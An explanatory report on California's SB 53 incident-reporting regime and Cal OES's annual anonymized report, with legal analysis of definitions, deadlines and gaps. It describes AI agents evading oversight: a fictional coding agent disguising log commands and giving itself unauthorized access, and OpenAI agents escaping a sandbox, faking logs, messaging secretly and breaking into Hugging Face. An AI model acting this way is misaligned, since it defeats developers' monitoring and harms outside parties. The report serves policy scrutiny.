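# California's annual anonymized reports on critical AI safety incidents

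## The law and the incident filings behind the reports

Starting January 1, 2027, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's emergency-management agency, must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about "critical safety incidents", a short list of serious events involving the AI models that take the most computing power to train. Developers of those models must report such events to the agency, and members of the public may. The duty comes from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The first report matters because little else of its kind exists. California exempts the individual submissions from its public-records law, and no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths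 News (2026) pointed out in *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*. The annual report may therefore be the only sign outsiders get that any incident was reported, unless a developer, a victim or a journalist makes one public.

The statute uses "report" for both a single submission and the yearly document, so calling a single submission an "incident filing" helps avoid confusion.

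### Why the law relies on disclosure

SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, build a "kill switch" into their models and face clearer liability for harm (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose work became the basis for SB 53 (Los Angeles Times, 2025, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*).

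*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out those experts' reasoning in June 2025, without taking a side on any particular bill. Their argument began with a shortage of evidence. Experts disagree about how likely the worst harms from AI are, and the companies hold most of the information that could settle the matter. An index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on what they disclose gave them an average of 15% for the effects of their models after release, the lowest score of any area. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which would require companies to publish more and build independent ways of checking what they publish.

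One of those ways is adverse event reporting, a standing system for companies or the public to tell a government body that something has gone wrong. The United States already has such systems for vaccine reactions, aircraft incidents and cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI incident reports would alert regulators to harms nobody had anticipated. Pooled reports could also reveal a weakness common to several companies' systems, and the burden on a company would be modest, since it has to report only when an event occurs. They also acknowledged that somebody has to define a reportable event, that the receiving agency needs staff who can investigate, and that companies may fail to report even when the law requires it. Compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, for example, appears to be low. They recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, combining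 mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and revising the criteria as reports come in.

SB 53 follows most of this advice. It sets no safety standard for models to meet. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the richest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and file a report when a critical safety incident occurs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), called this "a very light-touch approach". By then legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. To meet opponents' concerns, they had also limited some kinds of reportable incident to events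 that result in harm.

SB 53 does not follow Bommasani and colleagues' suggestion that policymakers consider letting the responsible agency widen the criteria as it learned. The law has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates each year to three definitions, all concerning who and what the law covers. The definition of a critical safety incident is not among them, and Cal OES has no power to change it. If the first year's filings show that this definition is too broad or too narrow, the Legislature will have to amend it.

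Opponents objected to the whole approach. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that developers would spend time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". The complaint may have merit against the frameworks and risk assessments, but it fits the incident provisions poorly because most of them apply only after somebody has been hurt or something of great value has been lost.

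### Whom the law binds

The law defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a model can become a frontier model after its original training run ends.

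A frontier developer is a person (in practice, a company) that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so the duties can start before a finished model exists. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. Summaries of the law sometimes get this wrong. For example, the digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, attributes the duty to "large" developers. The mistake is easy to make because the bill's subject line reads "large developers" and revenue does matter for enforcement. The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation and recoverable only by the Attorney General, applies only to large frontier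 developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must file, but faces no fine under that section if it doesn't. A lack of reports from smaller developers is therefore weaker evidence that no incidents occurred than a lack of reports from large ones.

"Catastrophic risk" needs more care, because two of the four kinds of incident depend on it. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes, arising from a single incident: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property worth over $1 billion damaged or lost. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

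- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acted in a way that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets the law's requirements for both size and conduct. Help with a weapon therefore counts only if the risk is also large enough. CalMatters presented the requirements as alternatives when it described catastrophic risk as 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in losses. The Legislature also excluded some cases, including information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The law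 does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

An event is reportable if it fits any one of these descriptions.

| Kind | What has to have happened | Actual harm required? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accessed, modified or exfiltrated a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) without authorization, and death or bodily injury resulted | Yes |
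| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialized, and harm resulted | Yes |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model caused death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Deception of the developer | A frontier model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

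For compromised weights and for loss of control, an injury to one person is enough to make the incident reportable, but property damage alone is not, however large. Stealing a model's weights without hurting anyone is therefore not reportable as a compromised-weights incident. Property damage counts under the catastrophic harm category, which sets a billion-dollar threshold. The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. It includes stolen weights that lead to property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. Incident filings follow the narrower definition.

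*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) singles out the clause on models deceiving their developers as the one that can make an event reportable before any harm has occurred. It contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose "serious incidents" rest mainly on harm already done. New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law, borrows California's definition. Nobody has to file a report when testers deliberately provoke a model into deceiving them. Outside a test, deceptive behavior is reportable only if it also demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the statute gives no measure of "materially".

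Accounts of the law often leave out deception. CalMatters wrote in September 2026 that companies must report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". That is a fair account of three kinds of incident, but it omits the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer. Someone who knew only about the first three would take a count of five incidents in the annual report to mean five events with victims, when all five could be cases of deception in which nobody was hurt.

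### One filing, from discovery to Cal OES

Suppose a fictional company, Larkspur, has trained a frontier model and uses it internally as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision. On March 3 an engineer notices gaps in the agent's activity log. For four days the agent has been relabeling some of its commands so that Larkspur's monitoring software would miss them, and it has used those commands to give itself access to systems it had no permission to use. No one was testing the agent for deception at the time. On March 9 Larkspur's safety team concludes that the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

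Larkspur has 15 days from discovering the incident to file with Cal OES. The deadline does not depend on when the behavior began, although the synopsis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counts from the incident. The statute does not specify when discovery happens. If the engineer discovered the incident on March 3, the filing is due by March 18. If Larkspur discovered it only when its team concluded that it was a critical safety incident, the deadline is March 24, and a slow investigation could push it later.

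If the company finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which could be a police force and need not be Cal OES. Larkspur's case does not meet that threshold. Advisers to the governor have since recommended cutting the 15-day limit to 48 hours and widening what companies report, according to CalMatters in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These proposals followed a run of cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026 and do not change the rules for filings already made.

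The reporting mechanism must collect four items. Larkspur would enter something like this:

1. The date of the incident: February 27, when the relabeling began. (The statute provides for one date, though the episode ran for several days.)
2. The reasons it qualifies: the model deceived its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test, in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.
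3. A short and plain statement: an internal coding agent disguised commands in its log and obtained access that it was not supposed to have.
4. Whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model: yes.

The statutory list does not include the number of people harmed, the cause, the remedy, how long the agent had been running before it misbehaved, or even the names of the developer and the model. The list is a minimum, and Cal OES may ask for more. Larkspur may amend its filing if it learns something new, but it doesn't have to.

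Developers and members of the public can both submit incidents confidentially through a secure online portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's page for the law. Cal OES must review the developers' filings but may choose whether to review the public's. If a Larkspur customer had noticed the agent's behavior and filed first, the law would not require Cal OES to review that filing.

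Cal OES or the Attorney General may share a confidential filing with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The Attorney General, who may read the filing, is also the official who can sue the company. Filing does not give the company immunity, although Bommasani and colleagues had suggested safe harbors as one way to counter underreporting.

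Some incidents might never be reported to California, because Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer may then comply with that instead. The federal rule does not have to require reports to California. No federal reporting law is in place, so this matters little for the first edition, but the count in a later edition could fall simply because companies had begun filing with the federal government.

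### Summaries of internal-use risk

Cal OES also uses the portal to receive summaries of large frontier developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. Developers must send a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. The summaries cover what could go wrong, so a developer may have to send one in a quarter without an incident. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, a tighter restriction than the one on incident filings.

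If Larkspur is large, its March episode could lead to an incident filing within days and a changed estimate, in its next quarterly summary, of how likely its agents are to evade monitoring. The annual report is required to cover only the filing, because the Legislature limited the requirement to critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If the engineer had caught the agent before it deceived anyone, Larkspur might have sharply raised its risk estimate and told Cal OES, but the incident count for the year would still be zero.

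## What the annual report must contain and when it is due

Section 22757.13(g) of California's Business and Professions Code contains all of SB 53's requirements for the annual report. Cal OES "shall produce a report with anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that it has reviewed since its previous report. It must leave out certain sensitive information and send the report to the Legislature and the Governor. Cal OES decides almost everything else about the report, including its length and categories.

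### The wording of the duty

SB 53 uses the verb "produce" for the annual report, which does not by itself mean "publish". Elsewhere in the bill, the California Legislature required developers to "clearly and conspicuously publish" their safety frameworks online, so it could have used similarly explicit language here. The public gets access to the annual report through a separate statute, discussed below.

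Section 22757.11 defines twelve terms, but "anonymized" and "aggregated" are not among them. The text also does not specify whose identity Cal OES has to protect. It could be the developer, the employee who signed the filing, a member of the public who sent one in, or anyone who was hurt. The best evidence is from July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had the annual report added to the bill. In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing that month, the committee wrote that the summaries would not reveal who had reported an incident or which large developer it concerned. That analysis describes an earlier draft and is not law, but the phrase "anonymized and aggregated information" went from that draft into the statute unchanged, so it is fair to assume that its meaning did too.

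That still leaves open how thoroughly Cal OES must anonymize the report. Deleting company names would satisfy a literal reading, but a stricter reading would also require the agency to remove any detail from which an informed reader could work out the name. Few companies train models above the computing threshold, so the stricter reading could mean removing a great deal.

The law sets no minimum number of incidents for "aggregated" information, so if Cal OES reviews one incident in a year, a total of one is as aggregated as the information can get. It is also unclear whether the word rules out describing individual incidents. Cal OES cannot include a paragraph about a single unnamed case if every piece of information must be both anonymized and aggregated, but it can if the requirement is only that the report as a whole contain totals. The "and" in "anonymized and aggregated" favors the narrower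 reading, but the committee's reason for wanting a report favors the broader one. The committee worried that officials able to respond to serious risks would overlook them if only one office saw the filings, and a bare total would do little to help those officials.

The report covers only incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed." Cal OES must review every filing from a developer, but SB 53 sets no deadline and does not define a review, which could be a quick check that the filing is complete or an investigation lasting months. Filings still awaiting review when Cal OES finalizes its figures will be missing from the report, and the agency does not have to disclose how many there are. Filings from the public may never be counted, because Cal OES is not required to review them.

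Section 22757.13(g) prescribes no table, categories, minimum detail or method of anonymization, so the annual report could be a single sentence stating that Cal OES reviewed four critical safety incidents. It could also break those four down by kind, by month and by whether they involved internal use of a model, and then explain what they had in common. A one-sentence report arguably conflicts with the act's purposes, since SB 53 calls for a liberal construction in light of those purposes and the Legislature's findings include a need to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks. That argument is respectable, but SB 53 provides no remedy against Cal OES for producing a poor report.

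The report's format may not be stable either. Section 22757.13 expressly authorizes Cal OES to make regulations only about recognizing federal reporting rules. Unless the agency commits to a template, its staff can choose new categories every year.

### The due date

"Beginning January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter" could set a deadline, or it could mean that the duty starts that day and a report at any time in 2027 would comply. Other provisions of SB 53 support the second reading. The Legislature wrote "On or before January 1, 2027", which is plainly a deadline, for both the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on definitions and a plan for a public computing cluster.

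California's register of agency reports, in the entry titled State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027, and later ones every January 1 through 2038. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, also reads the law as requiring Cal OES to begin issuing reports "By January 1, 2027". That is the sensible date to hold the agency to, but a register entry cannot change a statute, and Cal OES could argue that a first report issued in February complied. SB 53 sets no penalty for a late report. The register showed no filing in August 2026, and no first report had surfaced by early December.

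SB 53 sets no end date for the annual report, and the register lists the end date as "N/A". This is slightly unusual because the California Legislature requires its bill drafters to make new reporting duties expire after four years, unless the person requesting the bill directs otherwise.

### What the first report covers

Each annual report covers the period "since the preceding report," so the first has no stated starting date. The natural choice is January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect, because Cal OES had no filings to review under the law before then.

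The end of the period is harder to determine. Cal OES needs time to write and check the report, so it will probably stop counting incidents some weeks before sending it. If it stops on November 30, 2026 and sends the report on January 1, 2027, the first report would omit an incident reviewed on December 10. Read literally, the law starts the second report's period on the date of the first report, so the second report would omit that incident too. Cal OES can avoid this by stating its cutoff date and starting the next period the following day. SB 53 does not require it to publish either date, but readers need both to know what period a total covers.

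Even with clear dates, the year in which an incident happens may differ from the year in which it counts. Take Larkspur, the fictional developer whose coding agent hid its commands. Suppose that on December 14, 2026 it discovers another reportable deception, which began that week. It files on December 28, one day inside the 15-day limit, and Cal OES finishes its review on January 19, 2027. What happens next depends on the agency's timetable:

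- If Cal OES issues the first report on January 1, 2027, the incident is not in it. It belongs in the second report, due on January 1, 2028, more than a year after Larkspur discovered the problem.
- If Cal OES issues the first report late, on February 15, 2027, and includes everything it reviewed through the end of January, the incident appears about two months after its discovery.

An annual total covers the incidents whose reviews Cal OES completed in that period, not necessarily those that occurred in it, which complicates comparisons between years. Cal OES could reduce this problem by also listing incidents by the year they occurred, since every filing must give the incident's date.

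### What Cal OES must leave out

Section 22757.13(g) bars Cal OES from including information that would compromise any of the following:

- a frontier developer's trade secrets;
- a frontier developer's cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

The law also bars the report from including anything that another federal or state law prohibits Cal OES from disclosing. A privacy law protecting an injured person's medical details might be one example.

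These exclusions are mandatory. Once Cal OES concludes that a detail would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, it must leave the detail out, even if the public has a strong interest in knowing it. But an exclusion applies only if disclosure "would compromise" one of these interests, which ought to require more than a suspicion. The Legislature used looser language to justify keeping the filings themselves confidential, finding that they may contain information that "could threaten public safety".

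How much the exclusions remove should depend on the kind of information. In Larkspur's case, a table entry recording one deception incident during internal use would hardly expose a trade secret or help an attacker. An account of how the agent disguised its commands might help someone defeat the same monitoring software elsewhere. Cal OES therefore has good reason to cut technical descriptions but little reason to cut totals. If a total is missing, the likelier justification is that it would identify a developer. The exclusions do not cover embarrassment, so a company cannot rely on them merely because a figure would make the industry look bad.

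Cal OES has wide discretion because it applies the test alone and need not explain the result. SB 53 is stricter with developers. A developer that redacts a published safety document, such as a large developer's framework, must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 places no matching duties on Cal OES, so readers may be unable to tell whether the agency withheld anything, or how much. Officials also have an incentive to be cautious, because they can expect blame if they disclose something harmful, while few people will notice if they withhold too much. A short note in the report describing the kinds of information removed would help, and SB 53 does not prevent Cal OES from adding one.

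### How the report reaches the public

In SB 53, Section 22757.13(g) lists only the Legislature and the Governor as recipients of the report. The public may still have a right to see it, because Cal OES must send it to the Legislature "pursuant to Section 9795", which sets a general rule for agency reports.

The provision cites section 9795 without naming the code, but there is little doubt that it means the Government Code. Section 9795 of that code covers the submission of reports to the Legislature, and the parallel provision on the Attorney General's report, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, names the Government Code.

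Under the California Legislature's *Government Code section 9795*, the report should travel as follows:

1. Cal OES sends the report electronically to three officials: the Senate's Secretary, the Assembly's Chief Clerk and the Legislative Counsel, who is the Legislature's lawyer.
2. Cal OES includes a summary of no more than one page and sends that summary directly to every member.
3. The two houses note the report's arrival in their journals, and the Legislative Counsel adds it to a publicly available list.
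4. Cal OES posts the report on its own website. The report and summary must also give a web address for downloading it and a telephone number for ordering a printed copy.

The report must be published on the web, although section 9795 sets no separate deadline for this. The Legislative Counsel does not have to give copies to the public and may refer people to Cal OES or to the California State Library, which serves as the final repository.

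Members of the Legislature receive the full report only if they ask for it. Many will probably read only the one-page summary, so they may never see a caveat that Cal OES leaves out of it, such as a backlog of unreviewed filings.

### What an outsider can check

Section 22757.13(f) exempts the incident filings from the California Public Records Act, which gives people a right to request government documents. It also exempts whistleblower reports made under SB 53 and developers' assessments of the risks of using their own models internally. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on public access. The Legislature's stated reason was that these documents may contain information that could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident.

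The list of exempt documents does not include the annual report or Cal OES's own working records, such as its instructions for reviewing a filing or its rules for anonymizing one. A journalist could request the working records, although another exemption might apply. They would show what Cal OES means by "reviewed" and "anonymized" even if the report does not.

An outsider can easily check whether the report arrived on time and whether its summary matches its contents, but checking the figures is much harder. According to CalMatters, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped testing environments and attacked other companies' systems in 2026. If the first report gave a total of three incidents, an outsider could not tell from that number whether it included any of those attacks. A total of zero would show that Cal OES had counted none of them, but not why. The companies might have decided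 that the events did not qualify, Cal OES might have decided so after reading the filings, or the reviews might have been unfinished. A reader would need the filings to know which explanation was right.

Cal OES may share filings with the Legislature and the Governor, so a legislator could in principle compare the report with the documents behind it. SB 53 does not require this sharing, however, so Cal OES has a say in whether its own report can be checked this way. The Attorney General may also transmit filings, which offers another route.

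### How the duty changed before the bill passed

The annual report was a late addition to the bill. The July 8, 2025 version would have required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General, but did not require anyone to publish anything about them. Amendments that month from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a yearly report, in which the Attorney General would have summarized incidents, whistleblower reports and the results of independent safety audits. The committee said this would help "bridge the knowledge gap between regulators and industry".

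By September, the bill had made Cal OES responsible for the incident report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the near-final text. The Attorney General remained responsible for the whistleblower summary, and the bill no longer required audits. The sentence requiring the incident report kept most of its July wording, but the report now covered much rarer events.

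| | July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the incident report | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Other material in the same report | Whistleblower reports and audit summaries | None required |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always an incident | An incident only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, injury or property damage | Death or injury |
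| Deception of the developer outside a test | Always an incident | An incident only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model first reaching a danger threshold set by its developer | An incident | Not an incident |

The last row would probably have made the greatest difference. Developers set such thresholds for abilities like helping someone build a biological weapon, and a model can reach one without anything going wrong. Under the July version, legislators could have seen each year how many times developers found that their models had reached a new threshold. Reports under the enacted version will mostly cover events in which somebody has already been hurt, plus some cases of deception.

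The definitions could widen again. The state's recommendations of November 18, 2026, as listed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), include expanded incident reporting but no change to the annual report. If the Legislature adopted only the expanded reporting, Cal OES would have more incidents to summarize under the same loose instructions.

### The Attorney General's whistleblower report

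The Attorney General must produce a separate report on the same schedule, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about reports from covered employees. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The register's entry for this report, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, also lists January 1, 2027 as the first due date.

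The two reports may cover the same event. If Larkspur decided not to file and one of its safety engineers complained to the Attorney General, the complaint could appear in the whistleblower report while the Cal OES total stayed at zero. A large gap between the reports would be a reason to ask whether companies were filing everything they should, but it could not prove that they weren't. Employees may also complain about dangers that have not yet led to an incident, and neither report has to give enough detail for a reader to match cases between them. The whistleblower report will also omit complaints that employees made only to a federal authority or to their own managers.

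The Attorney General's list of exclusions includes one item that Cal OES's list lacks, the confidentiality of a covered employee, which suggests that the drafters did not trust the word "anonymized" to protect employees by itself. Cal OES's list protects a developer's secrets and security but does not mention its identity. One could therefore argue that Cal OES must leave out developers' names but need not remove every clue to them. However, the committee's July assurance that the summaries would not reveal the developer supports the opposite reading, and SB 53 does not resolve the conflict.

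### New York and Illinois

CalMatters describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as similar to SB 53. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was tougher than California's law in some respects. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and required independent audits. But a state can require companies to report incidents to it without having to report to the public itself, so the similarity does not establish that New York or Illinois must publish yearly totals like California's.

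Published totals from New York would be especially useful because the RAISE Act takes its definition of a critical safety incident from California's law. A developer covered by both laws could have to report the same incident to both states, so a large difference between the states' totals would need explaining, and adding the totals together would count some incidents twice.

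## Deciding which events are counted

An event is counted in the annual total only if someone discovers it, decides that it qualifies and reports it to Cal OES, and the agency then reviews the filing and includes the incident. Usually the developer alone handles everything up to the filing, so an event can go uncounted without any official hearing of it.

| Step | Who decides | Rule | How an event can drop out |
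|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Developer | The 15-day limit runs from discovery, which the law does not define | Nobody notices, or nobody looks |
| Judgment | Developer | The event must fit one of the four kinds of critical safety incident | The developer reads a doubtful case as outside the definition |
| Filing | Developer or member of the public | Mandatory for developers' frontier models, otherwise voluntary | The developer does not file, or reports under a federal rule instead |
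| Review | Cal OES | It "shall" review developers' filings and "may" review the public's | The review is unfinished, or Cal OES never opens a public filing |
| Inclusion | Cal OES | The report covers critical safety incidents reviewed since the last one | Cal OES concludes that the event does not qualify |

### From discovery to inclusion

SB 53 sets no standard for how hard a developer must look for incidents, and a developer's search can miss some. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of AI agents that broke rules in 2026, gives an example. Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems during hacking exercises, and in July it reported three. A later review found a fourth that the first search had missed.

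Once a developer discovers an event, it decides for itself whether the event fits the definition. It does not have to tell Cal OES about events it considered and rejected. Nobody outside the company is likely to see those decisions unless an employee complains or an investigator asks.

The law encourages developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models but does not require it. All four kinds of critical safety incident concern frontier models, so these incidents do not strictly meet the definition. Cal OES will have to decide whether to count the voluntary reports.

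A developer's 24-hour warning about an imminent danger may go to the police and not to Cal OES. In the text of section 22757.13 that Counsel Stack reproduces, the 15-day duty to report to Cal OES is "subject to" this 24-hour rule, so it is unclear whether a developer that has called the police must also file with Cal OES. The better reading is that both duties apply, because the law requires developers to report "any" critical safety incident to Cal OES and a company can easily do both. But a California Assembly committee analysis seems to treat the duties as alternatives, since it gives developers 15 days "unless the incident presents an imminent threat". On that reading, the most urgent incidents of the year could be missing from the count. Cal OES could remove the doubt by telling developers that it expects a report even if they have already called the police.

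Because amendments are optional, Cal OES could also count an incident under a heading that the developer no longer believes is right.

The annual report covers only critical safety incidents. If a cautious company reports an event that may not qualify, Cal OES can decide that it does not and leave it out. SB 53 does not require the agency to disclose how many filings it rejected, although that number would show whether companies interpret the definition more broadly than the state does.

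### The federal route

Subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 set out how a developer can switch to an equivalent federal rule:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal document, whose purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply with the federal document instead.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standards. If it fails to meet them, it violates state law.
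4. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation, which the agency must do if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

The state's count would not include incidents reported only to the federal government, but Cal OES would still know which companies had made declarations. It could publish the number of those companies so that readers would know the count covered only part of the industry.

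A designation requires a formal regulation, so anyone can check for one in the state's published rules. Cal OES has had little to designate so far. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that even the safety agreement the White House organized with major AI companies is nonbinding. But subdivision (h) also allows Cal OES to designate guidance documents, which bind a developer only once it chooses to rely on them. Cal OES could designate one without Congress passing a law.

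### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the safety filters it uses in its products and confined the AI agents to an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that roughly 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. No human directed the attack. According to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents accessed five customer data sets but affected no other customer-facing models, data sets or applications.

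The Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case for testing SB 53's definition, but even its filing deadline is hard to determine. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20. If the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it that day, the company had until August 4 to file. However, a team inside OpenAI had noticed problematic behavior as early as late May, when agents first reached the internet. If that was the discovery, the deadline passed in June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The correct deadline depends on whether the events of May and July were one incident or two.

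The attack injured nobody and did nowhere near catastrophic damage, which rules out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, even though "loss of control" seems to describe what happened. The remaining kind is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, shortly after the attack became public. They concluded that the incident might meet any one of its requirements, but it was far from clear that it met them all.

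#### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents had bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents might equally have been trying every available way to solve the task, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

Evidence published since then makes deception look more likely. Mission Local reported that METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log seems clearly deceptive, but it does not quite settle the matter, because the deception must also have served to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents could have escaped by exploiting a technical flaw without deceiving anyone. There may also have been less monitoring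 to subvert than expected, since Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI was not running a monitor on the agents' reasoning at the time.

The agents' motives remain disputed. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to cheat on the test, while METR found that they most often joined in out of curiosity about how the scoring worked. SB 53's wording concerns the techniques a model used, so a developer should be able to classify an incident without settling why the model behaved as it did.

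#### Was the test designed to produce this behavior?

Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's wording supports them. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment, not to see whether its models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

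The difference matters well beyond this case because developers test their most capable models extensively before release. If any test were enough to trigger the exclusion, most of what goes wrong before a model reaches the public would be exempt. Under the narrower reading, a developer can exclude only behavior that the test was designed to provoke.

#### Did it demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk?

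Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest requirement to meet. The attack did little financial damage and hurt nobody, so it was far from a catastrophe. They also pointed out that most improvements in AI models increase the possible consequences of the models' actions. If greater ability alone were enough, almost every new model would qualify.

There is also a reasonable case for counting the attack. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and this was a large one. The California Legislature's finding on the purpose of incident reporting, in *California SB 53* (2025), also refers to the government's ability to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and does not mention that anyone must be harmed first.

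The law does not specify the baseline for judging whether risk has increased, and much depends on it. If the baseline is the risk OpenAI believed existed before the attack, learning that hundreds of agents could escape and coordinate surely counts as a material increase. If it is the risk that models of this ability already posed, the attack revealed a danger without adding to it. The word "demonstrates" fits the first baseline somewhat better.

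Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a developer often cannot judge deception or increased risk without detailed information about the incident, which a reporting system is meant to produce. Under SB 53, the developer must make that judgment before sharing the facts, even though it has the most to lose from finding deception or increased risk.

### What Cal OES told legislators

Cal OES has taken the view that the incident was not reportable. On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a hearing on privacy and consumer protection that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. It is unclear from the remark which requirement the incident failed to meet. Snow spoke before METR published its evidence of faked logs late that month, so he may not have taken it into account.

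A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and no one expects an AI company to tell Cal OES when an employee falls for a fraudulent email. But it does not explain the decision about the Hugging Face attack, which was unusual because the company's own models carried it out.

Snow's statement will probably influence what developers file. A company with a smaller incident of the same type can now reason that if an attack by about 700 agents did not qualify, its own case does not either. The statement is not a regulation and does not bind a court, but developers have little other guidance on how the state interprets the deception category.

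Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, was less comfortable. She said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the Legislature passed it. She added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." A company with nothing to report can comply without filing anything, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that is breaking the law by not reporting.

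Neither Snow's reported testimony nor the agency's later statement included the number of filings received. With that number, even if it was zero, legislators would have known whether companies had used the law sparingly or not at all.

### The other incidents of 2026

Other developers have also disclosed incidents like OpenAI's. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. NPR reported that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places where they should not have been. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind was among the developers that had revealed nothing similar, but cautioned that this did not mean nothing had happened.

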